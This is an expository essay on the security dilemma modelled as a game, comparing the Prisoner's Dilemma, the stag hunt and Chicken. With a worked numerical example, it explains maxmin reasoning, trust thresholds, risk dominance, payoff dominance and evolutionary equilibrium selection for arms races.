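# The security dilemma as a game with two equilibria: why mutual arming can be both stable and more dangerous

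## The security dilemma and the games used to model it

The security dilemma is a problem in international relations in which steps that one state takes to make itself safer tend to make its neighbours less safe. Once the neighbours respond, the first state may end up poorer and no safer. Two governments that want only peace from each other can become heavily armed against each other in this way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model this problem as two sides that each either arm or refrain. One common version has two stable outcomes, one where neither side arms and one where both do, and both sides prefer the first. The puzzle is why they might stay armed even where that is more dangerous.

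### How fear alone can start an arms race

The political scientist John Herz (1950) named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He was writing just after the world had split into two blocs and acquired atomic bombs, but he thought the dilemma was as old as human society. He starts from anarchy, meaning that groups live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each group fears being attacked or dominated, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the gathering of power has no natural end. Herz called this a vicious circle, and it can arise without an aggressor as long as each group could hurt the others and cannot rule out that they will hurt it.

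Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), on which much later work builds, contrasts the security dilemma with life inside a country. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks it was indeed meant for use against Britain, but that the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy. Herz's circle shows that an arms race can happen without an aggressor, but whether a particular race did is a separate historical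 question.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

The simplest model gives each side two choices, Arm and Refrain. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, made the assumption explicit for games of this type: each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. Two choices on each side make four possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one side. If both sides face the same situation, four letters cover everything:

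| | The other side refrains | The other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This side refrains** | R | S |
| **This side arms** | T | P |

R is a side's payoff when both refrain, T when it alone arms, P when both arm, and S when it alone refrains. (The letters abbreviate reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff, names from the literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the idea using a relation he called countering. One combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, describes equilibrium in terms of beliefs.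 If each player expects the other to play its equilibrium strategy and chooses its own best reply, both expectations come true.

An equilibrium does not, by definition, have to be good for anyone. Nash pointed out that in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but that this need not hold in other games. Arming is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose by it. A game of arming can therefore have a better equilibrium and a worse one, both of which satisfy Nash's definition.

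Finding the equilibria takes only two comparisons. A side's best choice depends on whether R or T is larger if the other side refrains from arming, and on whether P or S is larger if the other side arms.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt

Teachers often present the security dilemma as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. Slides from a 2023 course published by MIT OpenCourseWare do so, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the example, and set two other well-known games beside it. Translated into the letters above, with 4 for a side's best outcome and 1 for its worst, the three games look like this:

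| Game | R | T | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both arm |
| Stag hunt (assurance game) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both refrain; both arm |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | One arms and the other refrains, either way round |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a side facing an unarmed rival gets a payoff of 4 if it arms and 3 if it doesn't. Against an armed rival, it gets 2 if it arms and 1 if it doesn't. Each side therefore arms whatever the other does, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Mutual restraint is not a second equilibrium, because either side would gain by arming.

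The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A party of hunters can take a deer only if every man keeps to his post, but a hunter who finds a hare within reach goes after it and cares little that his companions lose the deer. Jervis's hunter, unlike Rousseau's, prefers stag to rabbit and leaves his post only because he doubts the others. Jervis reads the hunt as a choice about weapons. The hunter's best outcome is trapping the stag together, which stands for cooperation and disarmament. His second best is chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts (being armed while they are disarmed), and his third is everyone chasing rabbits, which Jervis glosses as "arms competition and high risk of war". His worst is staying at his post while another man chases a rabbit (being disarmed while others are armed).

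That ranking is R, T, P, S from best to worst, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma ranking with R and T swapped. The swap creates a second equilibrium. A side now does better to refrain if its rival is unarmed (4 rather than 3), but still does better to arm if its rival is armed (2 rather than 1). Its best choice is always to match the other side, so "neither arms" and "both arm" are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call any game with this structure (R above T and P above S) an assurance game, or sometimes a trust dilemma.

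Jervis observes that the Prisoner's Dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. The stag hunt, or assurance game, has no offensive reason, because a side that knew its rival would stay unarmed would gain nothing by arming. Fear is the only motive left, so this game fits Herz's circle more closely. Proof that the rival will not arm would persuade a side to refrain in an assurance game, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The MIT slides are a little inconsistent on this point, because they attribute each superpower's continued buildup to uncertainty about whether the other was building weapons, yet they use a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each would have kept building even if it had been sure the other was not.

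The Prisoner's Dilemma differs less from the stag hunt when the same two sides play it repeatedly with no fixed end. Arming is then no longer the only rational choice, and Jervis analyses the game much as he does the stag hunt. In his account, each side would give up the power to defect if the other did too, but otherwise wants to keep it.

In practice it can be hard to tell which game a state is in, partly because people leave out the outcome that would settle it. Jervis found a British example from 1903. In a memorandum for the Committee of Imperial Defence, W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (T). If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel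 out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain (P). Nicholson favoured building. Jervis notes that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis. That outcome (R) was the existing situation, which by Nicholson's own account was as good as P without the expense. He left open whether a defensive advantage over Russia was worth the price of a railway, which determines whether Britain preferred T to R. If the advantage was worth the price, Britain's payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it was not, and Russia saw things the same way, there was also an equilibrium in which neither side built.

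### What the hunt leaves out

Jervis gives several reasons why a hunter might expect another to abandon his own first choice. The other man may not understand the situation, may be unable to control himself when he sees a rabbit, or may worry that a third man is unreliable. Voicing any of these doubts makes things worse, because it gives the others grounds to think that the speaker will leave. They then become more likely to leave, which makes it more reasonable for him to leave as well.

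International politics adds difficulties that the stag hunt lacks, and Jervis counts the security dilemma itself among them. Strictly speaking, then, the stag hunt does not model the security dilemma, although writers often use it that way. One difficulty is that a government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors to stay content. Another is that states seek safety by trying to control territory and supplies beyond their borders, which alarms others with a stake there. The security dilemma arises because weapons that protect one state threaten another. A payoff table does not show the reasons for this, but it does show the result. The gap between R and S is how much a side loses when its rival arms and it has no weapons, and the gap between T and P is how much it loses if it is already armed.

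The first of those gaps matters most for Jervis, who holds that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. In his example, a hunter who will starve if he misses one meal is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and highly trusts his companions. States that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack are more like well-fed hunters, who can wait and see. How badly off an unarmed state would be depends on its size, its borders, and whether weapons favour the attacker or the defender.

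### An example with numbers

Ranking the outcomes is enough to identify the equilibria, but not to measure how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each side starts with 10 points, representing everything it values in ordinary times. A side loses 1 point by arming and 100 points in a catastrophe, such as a war or a disastrous accident. Each percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe therefore lowers its score by 1 point on average. That chance is 1 percent, or 2 percent if both sides arm. A side that is unarmed while the other is armed loses a further 9 points because it is at the other's mercy.

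| Outcome for one side | Start | Weapons | Chance of catastrophe | Alone unarmed | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain (R) | 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| It alone arms (T) | 10 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Both arm (P) | 10 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 7 |
| It alone refrains (S) | 10 | 0 | −1 | −9 | 0 |

The example assumes that the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 percent when only one side arms. This is open to question, since one might expect a lone armed power to be a danger in itself. The example counts that harm in the 9 points instead.

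The four payoffs come from a game that the game theorist Robert Aumann made known in 1990. Aumann was interested in whether promises can help the players, and his version did not involve weapons. Charness (2000) ran experiments on the game in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, and Crawford uses it as his standard stag hunt.

The game has one equilibrium with both sides unarmed and another with both armed, because in either case neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. If neither side is armed, one that arms alone loses 1 point on weapons that bring it no benefit, so its payoff falls from 9 to 8. If both are armed, one that disarms alone saves the 1 point for weapons and gains another because the chance of catastrophe falls from 2 percent to 1. But it loses 9 points by being unarmed against an armed rival, so its payoff falls from 7 to 0. Each side would gain 2 points if both disarmed together.

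The lopsided outcomes do not last. If one side is armed and the other is not, the unarmed side can go from 0 to 7 by arming and the armed side can go from 8 to 9 by disarming. Whichever moves first, the pair lands in one of the two equilibria. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with certain odds. Crawford sets it aside as irrelevant to how people behave.)

The armed equilibrium would persist even if mutual arming were considerably more dangerous than this. When both sides are armed, each gets 9 points minus 1 for every percentage point in the chance of catastrophe, while a side that disarms alone always gets 0. If mutual arming raised the chance to 8 percent, eight times the unarmed level, each side would still get 1 point and would lose it by disarming alone. The armed equilibrium would disappear only above 9 percent, where refraining would be the better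 choice whatever the other side did.

### Two meanings of "risky"

In this report, danger is the chance of war, accident or other catastrophe in an outcome once the sides have reached it. Strategic risk is the risk a side runs because it does not know what the other will choose. Writers on arms races mean danger when they call mutual arming risky. Jervis's "high risk of war", for example, describes the outcome in which everybody is armed. Game theorists mean strategic risk when they say that the risky choice is to refrain from arming. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) says that in games of this kind there is a sense in which the choice leading to the better equilibrium is "risky" and the worse equilibrium "safer".

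In the example, danger is 1 percent if neither side arms and 2 percent if both do, so the armed equilibrium is twice as dangerous. But arming carries less strategic risk. A side that refrains gets 9 if its rival also refrains and 0 if its rival arms, while a side that arms gets 8 or 7. Arming therefore has the better worst case (game theorists call it the maxmin choice), even though it leads to the more dangerous equilibrium. A side can take the danger into account and still arm, because the payoff of 7 already includes the extra percentage point and is far better than 0. Crawford describes the main issue in the stag hunt as a tension between the stag's higher payoff and the greater strategic uncertainty of hunting it.

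Students in a laboratory experiment also favoured the choice with less strategic risk. Charness had students in Barcelona play this game for small sums of money, with every payoff multiplied by ten and the two choices labelled A and B. When they could not send each other messages, they picked the equivalent of arming 71 percent of the time. Both players armed in 60 percent of the pairings, and both refrained in 17 percent. Charness labels the armed pair "risk-dominant", which means roughly that arming is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to arm or refrain. The students had little at stake and no history with one another, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often states would arm. They do show that people sometimes give up the better equilibrium even when they have no enemy. The students did so increasingly often over ten rounds, in this game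 and two close variants.

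## Why arming has the better worst case

Arming is the maxmin (often spelled "maximin") choice in the running example because it guarantees a payoff of at least 7, while refraining can yield 0. Hubin's *Minimizing Maximin* states the general rule, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is better than that of any alternative. The payoff this action guarantees, here 7, is the side's security level.

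Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that a player can find its maxmin choice from its own payoffs alone, but needs the other player's payoffs too for equilibrium reasoning. A government that doesn't know what its rival wants can still work out the minimum payoff that arming guarantees.

### The proof

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. It holds in any assurance game where T is at least P, meaning that an armed side is no worse off facing an unarmed rival than an armed one. The payoffs then run R > T ≥ P > S. Arming pays T or P, so its worst payoff is P. Refraining pays R or S, so its worst payoff is S. Arming is the maxmin choice because P is above S.

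Leaving the decision to chance doesn't improve the worst case. If a side refrains with probability q and its rival arms, its average payoff is qS + (1 − q)P, which is below P whenever q is above zero.

Each side also gets P, its security level, in the armed equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium can give a player less than its security level, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven show, because a player who was getting less would gain by switching to its maxmin choice. The armed equilibrium is therefore as bad for both sides as an equilibrium of this game can be. But each side can guarantee its 7 points by arming, whatever its rival does. In the unarmed equilibrium each side gets 9, and its rival could reduce that to 0 by arming.

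The condition that T is at least P matters. One game in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's collection gives both players 4 if they both pick the first option, 2 if they both pick the second and 0 if they differ. It counts as an assurance game, but neither option guarantees a player more than 0, and a player can secure an average of 4/3 only by picking the first option at random a third of the time. An arms race would look like this only if being the sole armed power were worse than facing an armed rival, perhaps because other countries punished it.

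### Games in which caution means fewer weapons

In Chicken, the same rule leads each side to refrain from arming, because mutual arming is the worst outcome for both. With the payoffs given earlier (R = 3, T = 4, P = 1, S = 2), a side that arms gets at least 1, and a side that refrains gets at least 2. If both sides follow the rule, both refrain and get 3, but this is not an equilibrium, since either could get 4 by arming alone. In an assurance game, both sides arm if they follow the rule, and the result is an equilibrium because either would do worse by disarming alone.

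A maxmin player arms when P is above S and refrains when P is below S. In the running example, P drops below S at 9 percent danger, the same point at which the armed equilibrium disappears. Up to that point, more danger lowers the payoff that arming guarantees, but refraining still guarantees less.

In the "guns versus butter" model in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's paper, preparing for the worst means arming less than in equilibrium. Two sides each divide a fixed stock of resources between arms and production, then share their combined output in proportion to their arms. In the only equilibrium, each puts half its resources into arms. A maxmin player prepares for a rival that spends everything on arms and so produces nothing. Only the player's own output is then left to divide, and more arms would shrink it, so the player puts about 41 percent of its resources into arms. Two such players each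 end up with about 59 percent of their original resources, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium. The model is not an assurance game, because against an unarmed rival even a tiny arsenal captures all the output.

### Should a side look only at the worst case?

The maxmin rule is best justified in zero-sum games, where John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it leads to an equilibrium. In these games one player's loss is the other's gain, so a player pursuing its own interests will try to hold the other player to its worst payoff. In an arms race of the assurance kind, a rival that arms when the first side refrains hurts itself, getting 8 instead of 9. It would do this only by mistake, or because it expected the first side to arm. Hargreaves Heap and Seven suggest that people who believe the world is zero-sum may apply maxmin everywhere. Two governments that did so in this arms race would get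 7 each instead of 9.

The rule still has some merit. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that when a game has several equilibria, players who aim at different ones can end up below their security levels. Suppose each side in the running example picks one of the two equilibria at random and plays its part in it. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and the average payoff is 6, less than the 7 each side could have guaranteed itself.

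The best-known objection to maxmin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. Harsanyi (1975) raised it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, against the philosopher John Rawls's use of maxmin reasoning to support his theory of justice. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to Chicago to take it. Because the plane might crash, maxmin requires the dull job, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job is. He adds that someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi would instead weight each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. He accepts that maxmin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when the action it recommends has an expected payoff about as high.

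Under his test, whether a side should arm depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival equally likely to arm or refrain, arming yields 7.5 on average and refraining 4.5, so the maxmin choice is also the better bet. If it is 95 percent sure that the rival will refrain, arming yields 7.95 and refraining 8.55, so the maxmin choice yields 0.6 points less on average. Somewhere between these two probabilities is a trust threshold, the lowest probability of restraint at which refraining is the better choice, but arming is the maxmin choice both above and below it.

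The objection is stronger when arming guarantees a lower payoff. In *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, van Damme (1991) studies a version of this game in which the payoff for playing safe can vary. When that payoff is 7, as in the running example, he describes the equilibrium that corresponds to mutual arming as "much safer". If weapons reduced a side's payoff by 7 points instead of 1, arming would yield 2 if the rival refrained and 1 if it armed, while refraining would still yield 9 or 0. Arming would still be the maxmin choice, but by Harsanyi's standard a side should arm only if it thinks the rival more than 87.5 percent likely to arm.

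Harsanyi generally rejected the maxmin rule, but Hargreaves Heap and Seven recall that he and Aumann both leaned towards it in what Harsanyi called "unprofitable" games, where equilibrium play gives a player no more than maxmin would. The armed equilibrium on its own fits that description, but the game as a whole does not, because the unarmed equilibrium yields 9, which is more than maxmin guarantees.

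### When the odds themselves are unknown

A government can't look up how often this rival, in this situation, builds weapons, the way a traveller can look up how often planes crash, so it may not be able to settle on a single probability. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* gives a rule for decision makers who dislike it. The decision maker works out the expected payoff of each action under every probability it considers possible, then picks the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

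Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, because mixing hedges against the uncertainty. The rule becomes the expected-payoff rule that Harsanyi recommends if the set holds only one probability, and plain maxmin if it holds every probability.

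Suppose a side believes that the chance of its rival refraining is somewhere between 60 and 95 percent, and can't narrow it further.

| Chance that the rival refrains | Expected payoff from refraining | Expected payoff from arming |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 95 percent | 8.55 | 7.95 |

The lowest figure for refraining is 5.4 and the lowest for arming is 7.6, so the side arms, even though it thinks restraint more likely than not throughout the range. The example slightly overstates the effect of ambiguity aversion, since a side that simply used the middle of the range (77.5 percent) would also arm. With a range of 80 to 99 percent, ambiguity aversion changes the choice. The middle of that range favours refraining by 8.06 to 7.90, but the bottom favours arming by 7.8 to 7.2.

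Both actions have higher expected payoffs when the rival is more likely to refrain, so an ambiguity-averse side always judges them by its lowest estimate of that chance. Evidence that the rival is probably peaceful can change its choice only by ruling out the lowest estimates. A side that was sure the chance was at least 90 percent would refrain, since its lowest expected payoffs would be 8.1 for refraining and 7.9 for arming. This answers much of Harsanyi's complaint, because very unlikely contingencies no longer determine the choice. It also weakens the argument for arming, which now depends on what the side knows about its rival.

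Risk avoidance, which means giving worse scenarios more weight even when their probabilities are known, can also lead a side to arm. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes it from ambiguity and argues that it is the better basis for the Precautionary Principle. Suppose a side is certain that its rival will refrain with a probability of exactly 90 percent, but treats the 10 percent chance of arming as if it were 20 percent. It would then value refraining at 7.2 and arming at 7.8, so it would arm. Better intelligence about the rival could reassure a side that dislikes ambiguity by narrowing its range of estimates, but this side already has an exact estimate.

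Some experimental evidence suggests that ambiguity affects people in games of this kind. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) cites work by Kelsey and Le Roux in which players of coordination games tended to avoid ambiguous strategies and ambiguity had a larger effect in games than in decisions people made alone. It also cites a theoretical result by Eichberger and Kelsey that matches the contrast with Chicken. More ambiguity shifts the equilibrium in a direction that is worse for both players when one player's action makes the other want to do the same, as in an assurance game, and in a better direction when it makes the other want to do the opposite, as in Chicken.

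### Counting catastrophe as an outcome

So far the payoffs have included catastrophe only as an average. A 2 percent chance of losing 100 points counts as a loss of 2. Someone who takes worst cases seriously might call this cheating, since the worst thing that can happen to an armed side is surely the catastrophe itself. Listing it separately gives these payoffs:

| Choices | If no catastrophe happens | If a catastrophe happens |
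|---|---|---|
| This side refrains, the other refrains | 10 | −90 |
| This side refrains, the other arms | 1 | −99 |
| This side arms, whatever the other does | 9 | −91 |

The worst case is now −91 for arming and −99 for refraining, so arming is still the maxmin choice. Mutual arming doubles the chance of catastrophe, but the maxmin rule compares only the worst outcomes, however likely they are. Catastrophe is possible either way, and an unarmed side may also have lost 9 points to its rival.

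Those 9 points might hardly matter after a big enough catastrophe. If every catastrophe is equally bad, the two worst cases tie and maxmin alone cannot choose between them. Harsanyi describes how Rawls broke such ties when comparing societies. If the worst-off people did equally well in both, Rawls compared the second worst-off, and so on. Applying this rule to outcomes means setting the catastrophes aside and comparing the next-worst results, which again favors arming, with 9 against 1 for refraining.

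The maxmin advice changes only if a side can prevent the catastrophe by refraining, whatever its rival does. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only when both sides are armed. The worst case for refraining is then 1, when the rival arms and takes advantage, and the worst case for arming is still −91. Under maxmin, a side should then disarm even if its rival doesn't. Ruling out catastrophe only when both sides refrain would not be enough, because a side that refrains cannot be sure that its rival will too.

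Harsanyi's objection then counts against disarming. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent when both sides are armed and zero otherwise, the average payoffs are R = 10, T = 9, P = 7 and S = 1. This is still an assurance game, and a side that disarmed against an armed rival to avoid the 2 percent risk would lower its average payoff by 6 points. Disarming might not remove that risk, because it prevents accidents with a side's own weapons but not a catastrophe that the rival's weapons could cause by themselves.

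## How much trust it takes not to arm

A side that wants the highest average payoff should refrain from arming only if it is confident enough that its rival will refrain too. The confidence it needs depends on how much it would lose by refraining while its rival arms, and how much it would lose by arming while its rival refrains.

Let p be the probability that the rival refrains. Refraining then yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and arming yields pT + (1 − p)P. Refraining is at least as good when

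p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what a side loses by arming against a rival that refrains, and P − S is what it loses by refraining against a rival that arms. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

(P − S) / (R − T + P − S).

In the running example (R = 9, T = 8, P = 7, S = 0), a side loses 1 point by arming when its rival shows restraint, and 7 points by showing restraint when its rival arms. The probability of the rival's restraint must therefore be at least 7/8, or 87.5 percent, for restraint to be worth choosing. This means a side has to think its rival at least seven times as likely to show restraint as to arm. At exactly 7/8, both choices have an expected payoff of 7.875.

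The formula does not include the gap between R and P, which is how much each side gains from mutual restraint over mutual arming. Suppose each side got another 50 points whenever its rival refrained from arming, regardless of its own choice. R would rise to 59 and T to 58. Mutual restraint would then beat mutual arming by 52 points instead of 2, but the threshold would still be 87.5 percent, because a side can't earn the extra points by its own restraint and so has no added reason to refrain.

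More rivals make restraint harder. Suppose one armed rival is enough to put an unarmed side at its mercy. That side then has to be 87.5 percent sure that all its rivals will refrain from arming. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs about 93.5 percent confidence in each of two rivals, or 97.4 percent in each of five. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, makes the same point about teams whose output depends on whoever works least. Working hard can be a good bet in a team of two but a bad one in a larger team, even if each worker is just as likely to work hard.

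### Risk dominance

A side can use the threshold to decide whether to arm once it has estimated how likely the other side is to arm, but the threshold gives no basis for that estimate. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to fill this gap with a theory that would pick out, for any game, the one equilibrium that rational players should expect.

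One of their two main criteria is risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice is best for a player who gives the other even odds of either move. At even odds, arming yields (T + P)/2 and refraining yields (R + S)/2. Arming is better if T + P is greater than R + S, which is the same as

P − S > R − T.

The armed equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant if a side loses more by being the only one unarmed than by being the only one armed. In the running example, the first loss is seven times the second, so the condition holds. The condition is equivalent to the trust threshold being above 50 percent.

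*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) sets out the reasoning behind starting from even odds. An outside observer who doesn't know how confident each player is in the other treats every level from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. In the running example, a player refrains only if its confidence is at least 87.5 percent, so the observer puts the chance of restraint at 12.5 percent. The players can work this out too. Against a rival that refrains 12.5 percent of the time, arming yields about 7.1 and refraining about 1.1, so both arm. In a symmetric two-by-two game, this reasoning leads to restraint only if the threshold is below 50 percent.

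van Damme and Carlsson find the observer's starting assumption somewhat ad hoc. They show that small errors in what each player knows about the payoffs can lead to the same equilibrium without it.

When the two sides' payoffs differ, the test for each equilibrium is to multiply what one side would lose by being the only one to leave it by what the other side would lose. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the running example, the product is 7 × 7 = 49 for the armed equilibrium and 1 × 1 = 1 for the unarmed one. If geography protected one side so well that it would lose only 0.1 points by being unarmed against an armed rival, the product for the armed equilibrium would fall to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, and the unarmed equilibrium would become risk-dominant. The exposed side would still need 87.5 percent confidence that its rival will stay unarmed, but its rival would need only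 about 9 percent.

With three or more sides, the theories that van Damme and Carlsson compare no longer agree. In a three-person stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part, the hunters should give up the stag once a hare is worth more than a half, about 38 percent, a third or a quarter of one hunter's share of the stag, depending on the theory. So a claim that arming is risk-dominant is well defined for two rivals, but for a larger group it depends on the theory used.

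### Why more danger changes so little

Since mutual arming is the more dangerous outcome, one might hope that both sides would abandon it if it became dangerous enough. In the running example, the added danger lowers only the payoff P.

| Chance of catastrophe if both arm | Payoff if both arm (P) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8 | 88.9 percent |
| 2 percent | 7 | 87.5 percent |
| 4 percent | 5 | 83.3 percent |
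| 6 percent | 3 | 75 percent |
| 7 percent | 2 | 66.7 percent |
| 8 percent | 1 | 50 percent |
| 8.5 percent | 0.5 | 33.3 percent |
| 9 percent | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, mutual arming is no more dangerous than mutual restraint. Doubling the danger lowers the threshold by less than 1.5 percentage points. The armed equilibrium stays risk-dominant until the danger reaches 8 percent, where mutual arming is worth 1 point to each side and mutual restraint is worth 9. Mutual arming remains an equilibrium up to 9 percent.

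The threshold moves so slowly because a side deciding whether to disarm alone compares P with S, and S already includes the 9 points it would lose to an armed rival. Danger has to erase most of that margin before it affects the choice. Danger also leaves R − T unchanged, so a side that mistakenly distrusted an unarmed rival and armed would still lose only 1 point.

Other changes affect the threshold more. If weapons cost 4 points instead of 1, the threshold falls to 50 percent, because a higher price increases the loss from arming against an unarmed rival and reduces the benefit of arming against an armed one. Raising the price of weapons by 3 points has the same effect on the threshold as adding 6 percentage points of danger. Protecting the unarmed side also lowers the threshold, which would again be 50 percent if being at an armed rival's mercy meant losing 3 points instead of 9. This is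 the case of Jervis's well-fed hunter, who loses little if the others let him down.

The result depends partly on the assumption that one armed side alone adds no danger. If the danger is instead just as high with one side armed as with both, the threshold is 80 percent when the danger is 2 percent and about 29 percent when it is 20 percent. This kind of danger gives unarmed sides a strong reason to stay unarmed, but mutual arming remains an equilibrium however high the danger gets, because a side that disarms alone loses its protection without reducing the danger.

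### The case for expecting the better equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion is payoff dominance, which an equilibrium meets if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the running example, the unarmed equilibrium meets it, with 9 points against 7. When the two criteria conflict, the 1988 theory follows payoff dominance, so it selects mutual restraint in every assurance game where both sides prefer it, even at a threshold of 99 percent. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first while knowing that its justification was "questionable".

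The usual argument for payoff dominance goes back to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would agree on the better equilibrium, and since both know this, they should be able to reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, which is what a theory of individual choice ought to explain. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You both do best if you both accept, but Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate, even after a chance to talk it over. Accepting makes sense on average only if you are at least 90 percent sure the stranger will accept too. Refraining in the running example is a similar bet, with 1 point to win and 7 to lose.

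If both sides follow payoff dominance, and both know it, then each can be certain of what the other will do and no threshold matters. But this defense of payoff dominance would work equally well for a rule that both sides arm. Mailath raises this difficulty for any argument that players will follow a theory because they all know it. Such an argument needs a theory that already makes a unique prediction, and the dispute here is over which prediction to make.

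Another defence relies on team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" should do and then does their part, which leads to the better equilibrium. Reasoning this way can be rational for people who identify with the group, but two governments arming against each other are unlikely to see themselves as one.

Harsanyi later dropped the ranking. His paper *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. The theory converts these measures into a probability for each equilibrium and selects the most probable one. Payoff dominance has no obvious place in such a theory, which is probably why he gave it up. Each side would gain 2 points if both disarmed, but that gives neither an incentive to disarm alone, while the 7 points a side would lose by disarming alone give it a strong incentive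 to stay armed.

Harsanyi viewed the Cold War similarly. In a 1996 interview, published as *An interview with John C. Harsanyi* (d'Aspremont and Hammond, 2001), he recalled that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had wanted the United States to disarm unilaterally. Harsanyi thought there might be a moral duty to disarm if it could be done safely, possibly only by mutual agreement, but that disarming alone against the Soviet Union would have been "crazy". The problem, he said, was "mutual trust". The interviewers had asked him about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but his answer better describes an assurance game.

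### Selection by trial and error

The two criteria describe how very rational players might reason. Other researchers have modeled where less sophisticated players end up if they learn from experience and occasionally make mistakes. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one such model in 1993, and Peyton Young published another the same year. Mailath explains the first with a stag hunt among workers, an example that carries over easily to arming.

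Suppose 100 players meet in random pairs each period and play the running example. Each period has two phases. In the learning phase, players look at what the population did last period, and at least some of those making the worse choice switch to the better one. In the second phase, each player has a small chance of switching by mistake or as an experiment. Learning alone would bring the population to "everyone refrains" or "everyone arms", depending on where it began, and it would stay there. The random switches in the second phase can move it from one to the other if enough players switch at once.

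If everyone refrains, restraint remains the better choice as long as at least 87.5 percent of the population keeps to it. Twelve mistakes leave 88 players refraining, and learning brings the strays back. Thirteen leave 87, arming becomes the better choice, and learning carries the rest of the population into the armed equilibrium. Going the other way takes about 88 mistakes in the same period. (The figures are approximate, because players don't meet themselves.)

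When mistakes are rare, 13 at once are far more likely than 88 at once, so over a long enough time the population is armed almost always. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in symmetric two-by-two games with two equilibria of this sort, the share of time spent in the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100 percent as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero. The players don't need any theory about even odds. The result depends on which equilibrium takes more mistakes to upset, and that depends on whether the trust threshold is above or below one half.

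How long this takes is a serious problem for the theory. Suppose that each player errs in 1 percent of periods, and that learning corrects all stray mistakes before the next period. Thirteen or more of the 100 players will err in the same period about three times in 100 billion, so a population that started unarmed would stay unarmed for roughly 30 billion periods, longer than the age of the universe even if a period lasts only a year. If players err 5 percent of the time, the wait drops to about 700 periods. The wait is also shorter in small populations. With ten players and a 1 percent error rate, two mistakes in the same period are enough, and that happens about once in 230 periods.

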